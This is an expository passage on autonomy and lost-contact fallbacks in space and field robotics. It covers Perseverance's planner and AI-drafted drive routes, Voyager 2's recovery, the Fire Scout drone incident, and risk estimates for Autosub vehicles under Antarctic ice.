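The planner also controls when the rover sleeps and when it warms its motors and instruments. The CADRE rovers will have less control over when they sleep, since a timer will shut them down at fixed times. Perseverance's planner can't add a goal that people left off the list. Other programs on the rover make some scientific choices within an activity. For example, PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the arm, changes how it collects data while it scans a rock, as *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes.

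### How much more the rover gets done

Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, write that the rover's idle time has fallen "significantly" since the change. Chien's 2025 talk reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, in which the rover completed 96% of the optional activities the team had sent. These added about 7.7% to the activities the team had directly requested.

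That figure is a count of activities, so it is a poor measure of their value. It also leaves out the benefit Chien considers more valuable, which is that a rover that finishes its work with more charge in the battery needs fewer sols just to recharge and so completes a series of scientific tasks sooner. There is also no second Perseverance running on fixed times over the same ground for comparison. The 7.7% is best read as the extra work that fitted into the rover's existing days, as measured by the people who built the planner.

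Energy saved on one sol isn't always available on the next, because a full battery can't store more. So the team sends optional activities that can use the energy the same day.

Some measurements have improved too. SHERLOC, an instrument used to look for organic material, works best within a range of temperatures. When start times were fixed, engineers heated it early to be safe, and it was often past that range when the measurement began. The planner can start heating later if the day is warmer than expected and start the measurement as soon as the instrument is ready.

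### Two routes that an AI model drew

In December 2025 JPL tried automating part of the work done on Earth. A Claude model from the AI company Anthropic drew the waypoints for two drives in place of human drivers. It was a vision-language model, which can process both pictures and text.

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model used high-resolution orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. The model identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. It wrote the waypoints in the same command format that human drivers use.

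Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's software. This kind of simulation can catch a command that the rover would mishandle, but not a sand ripple missing from the terrain data.

Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, relays Anthropic's account that the engineers needed to make only minor changes to the model's route. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed sand ripples more clearly, and the engineers refined the route there. JPL's announcement says the route was made "without the input of human route planners", which seems true of the model's draft but not of the final version. It also says the model used the same imagery as human planners. However, Anthropic's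 *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says human planners use pictures from the rover's cameras as well as from space, while JPL's list of the model's inputs includes only data from orbit.

The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours, averaging about 98 metres per hour, close to the rover's usual speed with AutoNav. Claude's part ended before the drives began, although Semafor's *NASA trials AI-powered driving of Mars rover* (2026) reported that NASA had let AI "control" the rover for two days. During the drives, the rover's own software chose the path between the waypoints, as on other drives.

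Anthropic says engineers estimate that the method could halve route-planning time. JPL's announcement doesn't include this estimate, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the figure, and two drives are too few to establish an average. The estimate also covers only route planning, so the whole command cycle would not become twice as fast. Ten months later, Verma said the team was still exploring the use of generative AI for routes.

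### Remote Agent and the limits of testing

NASA had tried on-board planning long before Perseverance. In 1999 a program called Remote Agent ran on Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. The program made plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults. Reich and Chien list the experiment as lasting 48 hours. During the flight, a timing fault that the tests had missed stopped the software, and people on the ground had to deal with it. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) still credits the experiment with demonstrating important capabilities.

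A timing fault shows up only when events in the software happen in a particular order, such as when two processes reach the same step at almost the same moment. Engineers can run a program many times without producing that order.

The On Board Planner also has too many possible outcomes to test them all. It makes a new schedule about 16 times per sol. Even if each could turn out in only two ways, one day would have 2^16, or 65,536, possible versions. Reich and Chien explain that the team therefore concentrated on testing individual abilities, such as waking the rover or managing its heat, and ran fewer whole-day tests than earlier missions had. The team made the whole-day tests by converting plans that the rover had already carried out on Mars. About 500 sols of driving and drilling had produced many such plans.

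The team also proved mathematically that the scheduling calculation always finishes. The search for the right time to start heating might not have finished, so they replaced it with a table. The proof doesn't rule out every fault in how the planner works with the programs that control the rover's heat, power and sleep, so the team still needed tests on realistic hardware. Development began in 2016 and testing in 2021, and the rover made three short trials on Mars in mid-2023 before the planner took over.

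Even a well-funded mission can't always test everything before using it. When the team was ready to test new driving software in November 2024, Perseverance's twin on Earth was missing some of its wheel motors, which engineers had removed to find out how long they would last. The project still installed the software on Mars in August 2025, but where it could, it kept the new driving features switched off until the team had tested them.

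### Whether operators trust the planner

Operators who use the planner have to send a plan without knowing exactly when the rover will do each part. Before the change, over 150 staff completed a seven-session course. The team also needed a way to find out afterwards why the planner had made a particular choice. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes plans for ground tools that would predict the rover's schedule and later help reconstruct it.

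The rover sends back summaries of its schedules because sending every step of every calculation would use too much of the radio link's capacity. Engineers can then follow each step by running the same scheduling code on Earth from the same starting conditions.

Chien argues that the planner's record has justified the operators' trust. The planner has had very few problems, and none has made the team go back to fixed times. In a later talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) says the team had used it for over 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025. The team did return to fixed times around solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with radio contact. They may have wanted the rover to be more predictable while they could not reach it.

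This is good evidence that the planner is reliable, but weaker evidence that operators trust it. They may keep using it because it is now the standard method, even if they don't trust it. A better test would be to ask them to predict what the planner will do with a plan, then compare their answers with what it did. An operator who trusts the planner for good reasons should be right most of the time, and should know which plans are hard to predict.

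### What stays with people

The arm still needs close human planning because it puts expensive instruments within millimetres of rock. In February 2025, scientists wanted to use SHERLOC on the loose powder around a drill hole. The instrument can no longer focus itself, so the arm had to hold it within half a millimetre of the right distance. Engineers saw that tilting it towards the side of the heap would often make other parts of the arm's large tool head hit the ground. They had the rover flatten the heap with a contact sensor first, then marked an area around the hole where scientists could not choose a target.

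While the arm is moving, the rover stops it if the force on it exceeds a preset limit. In December 2021, the rover stopped the arm over a single newton, about the weight of an apple. Engineers found that the force varied with the rover's tilt and temperature, so they raised the limit. After similar stops in 2024, they wrote special limits for stowing and unstowing the arm.

People also decide how to recover when a drive goes wrong. In the autumn of 2024, the rover began to climb a hill that looked easy, but its wheels slipped so much that its drives repeatedly stopped early. The drivers noticed exposed rocks on the northern side, guessed that the ground there was firmer, and reached it by driving across the slope, sometimes backwards.

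A few weeks later, the rover crossed ground so plain that visual odometry could not find enough features to track. The rover ended two drives early as a precaution. The drivers knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself even after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. For the next drive, they switched off the usual rule and required a successful position check only once every 20 metres, and the rover got through. Under the original rule, the software would have kept stopping the rover. It took people who knew both the ground and the rover's design to judge that a looser rule was safe.

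This work depends on having enough experienced people. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 members left the robotic operations team during the period they cover, and that JPL could replace only 40% of the lost staff because of budget cuts. Freeing a stuck rover can be slow even with a full team. Opportunity took 39 Martian days to get out of a sand ripple in 2005. Spirit became stuck in soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it.

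## Lost contact: Voyager 2 in deep space and a Navy drone near Washington

Perseverance's drivers could get the rover off soft ground because it still received their commands. A machine that has lost its link depends on its fallback, usually a rule for what to do if no command arrives within a set time. NASA's Voyager 2 spacecraft and a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter both had such rules when they lost contact with their operators, Voyager 2 for two weeks in 2023 and the Fire Scout for some 20 or 30 minutes in 2010.

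### Voyager 2 points the wrong way

Voyager 2 left Earth in 1977, flew past four planets and kept going. It communicates through a dish 3.7 metres across, which has to point at Earth. On 21 July 2023 controllers sent a series of planned commands that accidentally turned the dish 2 degrees away from Earth. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) reports that the spacecraft could then neither receive commands nor get its data back to Earth. It was 19.9 billion kilometres away, and a signal took 18.5 hours to reach it.

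Engineers had already planned for a badly aimed dish. Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake. Each reset happens on a fixed date, so it works even if no software has detected a fault. Both Voyagers carry a table of pointing instructions, which the team extended in 2009 to last until 2030 (Matsumoto, 2016, *Voyager Interstellar Mission*).

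The team chose not to rely on the reset alone. "That is a long time to wait," program manager Suzanne Dodd said, as quoted in Connecticut Public's *After a 12.3-billion-mile 'shout,' NASA regains full contact with Voyager 2* (2023). On 1 August JPL announced that several antennas together had picked up the spacecraft's carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries its data. The signal was too faint to read, but it showed Voyager 2 was still working.

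NASA's station in Canberra then sent a much stronger signal than usual, which JPL called a "shout", telling the spacecraft to turn its dish back. Controllers had to wait 37 hours to learn whether this had worked. Data arrived at 12:29 a.m. Eastern time on 4 August, restoring contact 72 days before the October reset.

The design of the radio probably explains why shouting worked. A dish concentrates radio waves into a beam, and its width in degrees is roughly

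70 × wavelength ÷ dish diameter.

Voyager 2 receives commands at a wavelength of about 14 centimetres and sends data at about 3.6 centimetres. By this rule, its beam is about 2.7 degrees wide for receiving and 0.7 degrees for sending. Each beam extends only half its width from the centre, so a 2-degree error put Earth just outside the receiving beam but far outside the sending one. A stronger transmitter on Earth could make up for the weak reception, but nobody could strengthen Voyager 2's own transmitter, so its data stayed unreadable until the dish turned.

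### Fault protection and safe mode

Fault protection is the combination of equipment, software and procedures that detects faults in a spacecraft and responds to them. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to JPL's practice, assigns a fault to the spacecraft only if people can't practically handle it or if it needs action within two weeks. People on the ground handle the rest, diagnose every fault and decide when to return the spacecraft to normal operation.

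The usual automatic response is safe mode, which JPL's engineers also call "safing". The spacecraft cancels its stored list of commands, switches off equipment it doesn't need and turns so that it can receive new commands. It should be able to stay in this state for at least two weeks. If it can't do everything at once, protecting the hardware takes priority, followed by receiving commands and then sending data. It should not restart the cancelled work by itself, even after the danger has passed.

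Safe mode would be the wrong response during an event that can't be repeated, such as the engine burn that puts a probe into orbit around a planet. A probe that stopped its engine to wait for instructions would fly past the planet. The guide therefore reverses the priorities for such events, and the spacecraft has to finish the manoeuvre even at some risk to itself.

In January 2020, a fault-protection routine responded more mildly by switching off Voyager 2's science instruments. The spacecraft was operating normally again by early March, according to JPL's *Voyager 2 Returns to Normal Operations* (2020).

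False alarms are common enough that the JPL guide requires them to be harmless outside critical events. A fault response can also cut contact itself. On 16 October 2024, engineers told Voyager 1, Voyager 2's twin, to turn on a heater. Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter* reports that the spacecraft should have had enough power, but the command set off its fault protection. Two days later, engineers could not find its signal. The spacecraft had switched to an older, weaker transmitter. NASA says the team did not yet know what had triggered the response, so they checked that this transmitter worked before risking a return to the usual one.

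The guide allows fault protection to guard against operators' errors but does not require it. The July 2023 commands were such an error, and a spacecraft that executes its commands correctly may have no fault to detect. The scheduled reset avoids this problem because it corrects the aim whatever the cause. The shutdown timer on the CADRE rovers has the same advantage.

### The command-loss timer

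A command-loss timer measures how long a spacecraft has gone without a particular command from Earth. The timer restarts from zero each time the command arrives. If it reaches a set limit, the software treats the silence as a possible fault on board and tries to restore reception.

Matsumoto gives the limit for the Voyagers as six weeks. The team tries to send the reset command every week, so five in a row can fail to arrive without the spacecraft reaching the limit. Usually no antenna is free to listen for confirmation, so the team infers from later status data whether the command arrived.

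When the timer runs out, the spacecraft tries a different arrangement of the hardware that could be blocking commands, waits, and tries another if no command arrives. The wait has to be longer than the round-trip delay. In 2023, signals took 18.5 hours to travel between Voyager 2 and Earth, so even an immediate reply to the first change would reach the spacecraft 37 hours after that change. If the spacecraft switched every 24 hours, it would already be using a different arrangement by then. Engineers have lengthened the waits to allow for the distance and for a smaller team, which shrank from about 50 people in 1990 to the equivalent of 12 by 2016.

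Voyager 2's receiving hardware was not at fault in July 2023. If the six-week limit still applied, the timer would have run out by about 1 September, and the routine would have begun switching healthy equipment. That would not have turned the dish, so the October reset would still have been necessary.

Unnecessary switching is also riskier on Voyager 2 than on a newer spacecraft. Voyager 2 has had no spare receiver since 1978, and its faulty relay system sometimes issues extra power commands alongside the intended one. In 1998 this fault turned off part of a transmitter and cut all communication for two and a half days. Engineers have changed the command-loss routine to reduce the danger, but they can't repair the relays.

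If reception never returns, Voyager 2 has one more fallback, the Backup Mission Load, a reduced programme of work that it can continue without further commands. Neither Voyager had used it by 2016. The team was then planning to add a schedule for switching off heaters and instruments, since the power supply falls by about 4 watts a year and a spacecraft that can't receive commands would have to save power on its own.

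### How long the timer should run

A short timer responds quickly to a real fault but also reacts to harmless gaps. To see how the two compare, take a spacecraft that expects one contact a day, and suppose that one contact in twenty fails by chance. The probability that three given contacts in a row all fail is

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000.

The spacecraft makes a new attempt every day, though, so over a long mission even an unlikely run will eventually happen. If p is the chance of a miss and n is the number of misses that sets off the timer, the average number of days until the first false alarm is

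(1/pⁿ − 1) ÷ (1 − p).

For three misses this gives about 8,420 days, or 23 years.

An engineer also has to compare the losses from false alarms and unattended faults. Suppose each false alarm loses seven days of science, while a real fault happens once in ten years and does damage equal to ten days of science for each day it goes unattended. The last column of the table adds up both losses over ten years.

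| Misses before the timer acts | Chance that they all fail | Average time to a false alarm | Loss in ten years (days of science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 20 days | about 1,290 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 14 months | 81 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 23 years | 33 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 461 years | 40 |

Three misses is the best setting here. Waiting for a fourth would almost eliminate false alarms, but any real fault would go unaddressed for another day. Two misses would be better if a day's delay did as much damage as losing a hundred days of science, and four would be better if it did only as much as losing one.

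The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but often they aren't, because a storm or a broken antenna can spoil several contacts in a row. If one miss raised the chance of another the next day to 1 in 2, the probability of three in a row would be 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 80. That is a hundred times the probability with independent misses, so the timer would need to be longer.

The length of a timer also depends on people's working hours. The Voyagers have another timer, which turns the spacecraft to face the Sun. Engineers lengthened it from 2 days to 30 because a small team with limited antenna time could not be sure of responding to a problem within 2 days.

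### The Fire Scout leaves its route

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter built by Northrop Grumman. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* describes it as nearly 24 feet long, with a maximum weight of 3,150 pounds. On 2 August 2010, the Navy was testing one at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that operators lost the link about 75 minutes after takeoff.

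The Fire Scout was supposed to return to the airfield and land if it lost contact. Instead it flew 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators regained control when it was at about 2,000 feet and still about 40 miles from the city.

Reports differ on how long that took. A Navy spokesman said about 20 minutes in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, whereas Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) says the Navy confirmed more than half an hour. The distance of 23 miles fits either report, since a helicopter could average 69 miles per hour for 20 minutes or 46 miles per hour for 30.

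The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and that the software then abandoned the routine. If this is right, the cause was a timing fault, like the one that stopped Remote Agent in 1999, and repeated tests could easily have missed it.

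The incident also shows a weakness in rules that take effect when contact is lost. A link often fails intermittently, so a few commands still get through. The software has to treat a late command either as proof that the operator is back or as a stray message. The Fire Scout's software apparently did neither properly, since it stopped the drone's return without restoring an operator's control.

Operators restored the link by moving to another ground control station, then commanded the Fire Scout helicopter to land at Webster Field, a nearby Navy airfield. The aircraft's receiver must therefore have been working, at least by then.

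The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts, according to Defense One, then changed the software and added operating restrictions. It had hoped to resume flying in early September, but FlightGlobal reports that flights resumed on 10 October. The spokesman said there had been no similar incident in about 1,000 hours of flying. The software flaw was presumably present for some of those hours, so the record is better evidence that the timing needed to trigger it was rare than that the software was safe.

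Aircraft had entered the restricted area around Washington about twice a day since September 2001, according to official figures cited by CBS News. Most had a pilot on board whom a controller could try to radio and tell to turn round, but nobody could redirect the Fire Scout until its link returned. The Register reports a more serious case, in which a US fighter shot down an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan because operators could not regain control and it was heading for the border.

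### Lost-link procedures

Aviation authorities use a broader term, "lost link", for the loss of either the uplink, which carries commands, or the downlink, which shows the pilot what the aircraft is doing. The *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, includes the fallback in its definition, stating that an aircraft that loses its link "will perform a predictable or planned maneuver". The Fire Scout did not, which shows why controllers also need a rule for aircraft that fail to perform the maneuver.

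Operators choose from a few basic actions, and often combine them:

- Hold. The aircraft circles at a chosen point. Most interruptions are short, so this often gives the link time to return.
- Climb. Radio links to the ground generally need a clear line of sight, and height extends it. From 2,000 feet the horizon is about 55 miles away over flat ground, and from 8,000 feet it is about 110.
- Return. The aircraft flies a set route back to base, where operators can reach it with a direct radio link even if a satellite link has failed.
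- Land or end the flight. If recovery isn't possible, the aircraft goes to a place chosen beforehand where a crash would endanger as few people as possible.

A drone might circle for ten minutes, climb to 8,000 feet, follow its route home and land. Someone has to choose the place, height or time for each step before takeoff. These choices are pre-set control, and the software that detects the lost link and starts the procedure is indirect control. The Fire Scout's operators had chosen a sensible fallback, but the software failed to carry it out.

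The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) introduced the American instructions for air traffic controllers. Lost-link procedures should include at least the route, the points where the aircraft will circle, its altitudes, how people will communicate, and the places where the flight can end. The operator agrees on these procedures with the FAA when applying for permission to fly. Controllers must have them at their desks "in their simplest form".

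When a drone loses its link, it can send the code 7400 through its transponder, the radio device that identifies an aircraft on a controller's screen. The controller looks up the procedure for that flight and clears other traffic out of the way. If the drone does not follow the procedure, the controller treats it as a possible emergency. Some drones, such as the Global Hawk, may instead send 7600, the older code for an aircraft that has lost radio contact, and controllers handle them the same way.

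These instructions are now part of the FAA's main order for controllers. A 2024 copy, *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, has the same minimum contents. The latest change to the order is dated 9 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

International rules are less advanced. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has adopted standards for operating remotely piloted aircraft across borders. ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* says they will apply from 26 November 2026, the same date ICAO set for separate standards on the control link. But *B.3.1.8 RPASP*, a paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), reports that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended delaying the operating standards to November 2030.

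### Why controllers need to know the route

A controller keeps aircraft apart by predicting where each will be in the next few minutes. Suppose a drone is flying at 110 knots and an airliner is 10 nautical miles behind it, at the same altitude, at 250 knots. The airliner is closing at 140 knots, so the controller has three minutes before the gap shrinks to 3 nautical miles, a common minimum near busy airports. If the drone suddenly turns back, the two approach each other at 360 knots and the controller has 70 seconds.

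Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, tested how much such manoeuvres matter. They asked 12 retired controllers who had worked in the busy airspace around Los Angeles to manage simulated traffic there, including one drone. In some runs the drone lost its link, then either kept to its planned course or turned back towards base, after one minute or after eight. In others it lost oil pressure and made an emergency landing. Each controller also had two runs in which nothing went wrong.

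The researchers found no significant difference among the procedures, or between the procedures and the normal runs, although they had expected sudden turns to make the work harder and less safe. Aircraft came too close about 0.6 times per run on average. The one-minute turn had the highest figure, 0.83, but with so few controllers this could easily have been chance.

The controllers did have clear preferences, which were the same for safety, efficiency and workload. They ranked staying on course first, turning back after eight minutes second, turning back after one minute third, and the emergency landing last. Fern and colleagues conclude that standard procedures should change the drone's course and altitude as little as possible.

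This is reasonable advice, though the experiment gives it limited support. The controllers were unusually experienced, and there was no run without a drone for comparison. More importantly for the Fire Scout case, the simulated drone always carried out its procedure, and its pilot contacted the controller when something went wrong. The experiment therefore tested different predictable fallbacks and can't show how well controllers would cope with an aircraft that flew somewhere nobody had planned.

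### Waiting in deep space and in shared airspace

Waiting until October would have done Voyager 2 fairly little harm. JPL expected it to stay on its trajectory throughout the silence, and there was no traffic to avoid. Its power supply would have fallen by about one watt. The main loss would have been 86 days of scientific data, since whatever the spacecraft sent in that time would have missed Earth.

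The Fire Scout was burning fuel and covering roughly a mile a minute in airspace that other aircraft used, so a timer measured in weeks would have been useless to it. But the controllers' preference for the eight-minute delay suggests that an immediate response isn't necessarily best either. A drone flying at 110 knots travels nearly 15 nautical miles in eight minutes, but the controller already knows its course and can use the time to move other traffic. Delay is tolerable in shared airspace if the aircraft's path is predictable and it has enough fuel left for the rest of the procedure.

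People other than a drone's operator, such as air traffic controllers, need to know what the drone will do if it loses contact. If the operator changes the return route at the last minute and the controller still has the old one, the flight may become more dangerous, even if the new route is better. Voyager 2's fallback routines concern only its own team, so engineers can revise them whenever the link works without telling anyone else.

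A spacecraft can drift in safe mode for weeks, but an aircraft has no equivalent. Even a drone that circles as planned will run out of fuel, so its lost-contact procedure has to bring it to the ground. Other machines can respond differently when they lose contact or can't determine what to do. A driverless taxi can stop in the road, and some attack drones continue to their target.

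## Robot submarines under Antarctic ice: accepting the risk before the dive

Scientists send robot submarines called autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) under ice shelves, the floating edges of glaciers, to learn how seawater melts the ice from below. An AUV has no crew and no cable. Losing the communication link is a fault for a drone, but an AUV under an ice shelf is normally out of contact for most of its mission. Nobody can rescue it there, so its owner has to decide before the dive how large a chance of losing it is acceptable.

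### No radio, slow sound and no surface

Seawater blocks satellite positioning signals as well as radio commands. Sound travels much further, but only at about 1,500 metres per second. If an AUV were 55 kilometres from its ship, a sound signal would take 73 seconds to go there and back, 28 times as long as a radio signal takes to go to the Moon and back. Underwater modems rarely reach that far, and they send data slowly. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte picture would take more than two hours to send.

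Autosub3, a British AUV 6.7 metres long, travels at 1.7 metres per second. If it detects an ice wall 100 metres ahead, it has 59 seconds to avoid it. An acoustic signal would take longer than that to reach a ship 55 kilometres away and return, so the ship could not help even with a perfect link and an operator who responded instantly.

Without satellite positioning, an AUV estimates its position from its heading and speed. It measures its speed by bouncing sound off the seabed or the ice. If that measurement is wrong by half a percent, the estimated position will be off by 275 metres after 55 kilometres.

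In open water, an AUV with a serious fault can float to the surface, get a satellite fix and radio its ship. Under an ice shelf, floating up leaves it pressed against the underside of the ice. It can instead turn round and swim out, but only if its motor, rudder and navigation still work.

### Autosub2 under the Fimbul Ice Shelf

Autosub2, Autosub3's predecessor, disappeared on 16 February 2005. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) report that it was under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the edge of the Fimbul Ice Shelf. Fazackerley (2005), in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, puts its cost at £1.5 million and reports that it vanished on its second dive under the ice, after getting into trouble and trying to float up.

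Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, concluded that a technical failure on the vehicle caused the loss, but nobody could recover the vehicle to identify the failure. The inquiry board judged it equally likely that the vehicle lost power or that an abort command ended its mission. An abort would have sent it up into the ice, so its own safety response may have caused the loss.

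The board also estimated the probability of each possible source of the fault: 52% for manufacture and assembly, 25% for maintenance, 14% for design, 7% for operations and 1% for external causes. These figures were judgements, and *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) reports that the inquiry's method required its experts to agree on each one. The board could advise engineers to pay more attention to connectors and wiring, but it couldn't tell them which connector, if any, had failed.

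It found the team's engineering sound but called the lack of a formal procedure for assessing risk "a major management weakness". One of its main recommendations was to create such a procedure for AUVs.

### Turning old faults into a chance of loss

*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes the procedure that followed. First, the "responsible owner" states an acceptable probability of losing the vehicle, based on what it costs to buy, run and replace. For Autosub3, the responsible owner was the director of the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton. In a company, it would be the chief financial officer.

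The lead scientist then lists the missions and how far each will go in open water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Engineers calculate the probability of losing the submarine over the whole list. If that probability is below the owner's limit, the missions can go ahead. Otherwise the team has to reduce the risk or drop some missions.

The engineers could not calculate this probability from past losses, because Autosub3 had never been lost. They had a list of 67 faults from 43 missions, all in open water. Mechanical problems made up about 30% of the faults, and the next largest group involved the acoustic link meant to help people follow the vehicle.

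Eight outside experts judged 63 of these faults, and the centre's own engineers judged the rest (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010, *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*). For each fault, the experts estimated the probability that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in each environment. On one mission, for example, the abort system could not reach the depth controller over the vehicle's internal network for 403 seconds, and the mission ended early. The experts put the chance of losing the vehicle to this fault at about 75% under an ice shelf, where a ship could not collect it as it could in open water.

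The engineers combined these judgements into a survival curve, which shows the chance that the vehicle is still safe after a given distance. They adapted a standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

chance of survival = (1 − p₁/n₁) × (1 − p₂/n₂) × …

Each bracket stands for one fault, where p is the experts' probability that the fault causes a loss and n is the number of recorded runs that reached the distance at which it occurred. Suppose one fault with p = 0.8 occurred at 5 kilometres, which 40 runs had reached, and another with p = 0.5 at 60 kilometres, which 10 had reached. The chance of survival falls to 0.98 after the first and to 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93, after the second. Earlier versions of the calculation treated every fault as either certain to cause a loss or harmless.

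Based on the optimistic experts' figures, the vehicle's chance of surviving under an ice shelf fell by about 0.1 over the first 30 kilometres but by only 0.02 over the next 70. Dangerous faults tended to appear early, so the team could run the vehicle for a "monitoring distance" in open water, where a ship could recover it, and send it under the ice only if nothing had gone wrong.

### Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier

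In January 2009 a British and American expedition took Autosub3 to Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica. Before leaving, the scientists drew up a minimum and a desired set of missions, each with and without sea ice in front of the glacier. The first column of figures below gives the risk before any precautions, from the optimistic experts' estimate to the pessimistic experts' estimate.

| Missions | Estimated chance of loss | Director's limit | Monitoring distance needed |
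|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 26–56% | 10% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 40–81% | 17% | 33 km |
| Desired, no sea ice | 53–86% | 20% | 43 km |
| Desired, with sea ice | 64–96% | 23% | 48 km |

Every estimate was well above the limit. The team redesigned a faulty actuator (a motor that moves the vehicle's steering surfaces), removed that mission's faults from the data and added a monitoring distance. The 2008 report gives calculated risks of 10%, 17%, 20% and 23%, which exactly match the director's limits. The engineers could have produced this match by lengthening the monitoring distance until the risk fell to the limit. But 17% and 23% are odd limits to choose without seeing a calculation. If the director saw one first, the limits show that someone accepted the risk, but not that anyone tested it against an independent standard.

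The first three missions under the ice each went 30 kilometres in and came back safely. The fourth was supposed to go 60 kilometres in, staying 100 metres above the seabed. The vehicle hit the ice after its collision avoidance failed, and an emergency routine ended the mission 55 kilometres from the ice edge. Its nose was damaged, but it navigated back to the meeting point in open water.

It had also discovered a ridge about 300 metres high across a seabed that the planners had assumed was fairly flat. The scientists asked for two more missions to study it. Three of the centre's own experts judged that a collision like this had a 58% chance of causing a loss, and the engineers added the figure to the model. They used a Weibull curve, a smooth formula for equipment whose failure rate changes with use. For a distance of d kilometres, the chance of survival was

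S(d) = e^(−(d/3055)^0.5716).

This gives a 0.911 chance of completing 48 kilometres safely and a 0.868 chance of completing 100. The chance of reaching 100 kilometres after completing the first 48 safely is 0.868 ÷ 0.911, or 0.953, so the risk is 4.7%. Brito and Griffiths published about 5% for each mission and 9% for the two together. Without a monitoring distance, the risk would have been 13% for each mission.

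This calculation wrongly counts the 48 kilometres of monitoring as part of the 100, which the paper describes as the distance under the ice. A vehicle that travels 48 kilometres in open water and then 100 under the ice has gone 148, and S(148) is 0.838. By the same formula, the risk is then 8% for each mission and 15% for both. The combined risk is still below the 20% the director had accepted for the original set, but well above 9%.

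The first of the new missions may also have fallen short of the full monitoring distance. It covered 157 kilometres, including 55 in under the ice and presumably 55 back out, which leaves 47 for the approach and return combined. The team may have counted a 27-kilometre test run, made after the repairs, towards the monitoring distance.

For this mission, people programmed the vehicle to turn back about 50 kilometres in, or sooner if the gap between the seabed and the ice narrowed to a set minimum. The gap reached that minimum first, so the vehicle turned round on its own. Both missions succeeded, and Autosub3 had covered 510 kilometres under the ice by the end of the campaign.

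### How far to trust the estimates

The experts disagreed widely. Averaged over all 63 faults, one put the chance of loss under an ice shelf at 7% and another at 39%. The expert who gave 39% had put the chance of loss in open water at only 0.3%, the second-lowest estimate, so the gap seems to reflect disagreement about the ice itself rather than general pessimism.

The experts also disagreed about particular faults. One network failure had sent the vehicle to the surface. The pessimists gave this fault an 84% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, while the optimists put the chance no higher than 41%. The team calculated a separate curve for each group. This was better than hiding the disagreement in one average, but the optimistic curve for ice shelves came from only two experts.

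Autosub3's safe return is weak evidence about who was right. A vehicle with a 20% chance of loss would survive the campaign 80% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would survive 40% of the time, so Autosub3's survival favours the lower estimate by only two to one.

A harder problem is that the list contains only observed faults, almost all from vehicles that returned. When a fault destroys a vehicle under the ice, the evidence is usually lost with it. Nobody could add the fault that destroyed Autosub2 because nobody knew what it was. The collision under Pine Island Glacier entered the model only because Autosub3 survived it.

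Repairs can also introduce new faults. During trials in Norway in 2007, a newly designed actuator overheated on its first mission, and Autosub3 spent most of the mission circling at depth. The model included this fault, but the episode is a reason to be cautious about removing old faults from the data once engineers believe they have fixed them. Brito and Dawson (2020) point out that earlier research had not examined how reliably experts judge whether a repair will work.

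Later, in the Celtic Sea, a faulty navigation sensor sent Autosub3 the wrong way. It hit the seabed and became tangled in a discarded fishing net. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* reports that an emergency beacon revealed its position and a ship recovered it a few weeks later. If the same accident had happened under an ice shelf, the vehicle would probably have been lost.

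So the method can't give a reliable total for the risk. It is more useful for comparing plans, since a monitoring distance or a shorter route should reduce the risk whatever its exact size. It also gives the owner something definite to approve. Brito and Griffiths argue that it helped the team make a case for continuing after the collision, when the team might otherwise have had to guess.

### Ran under the Dotson Ice Shelf

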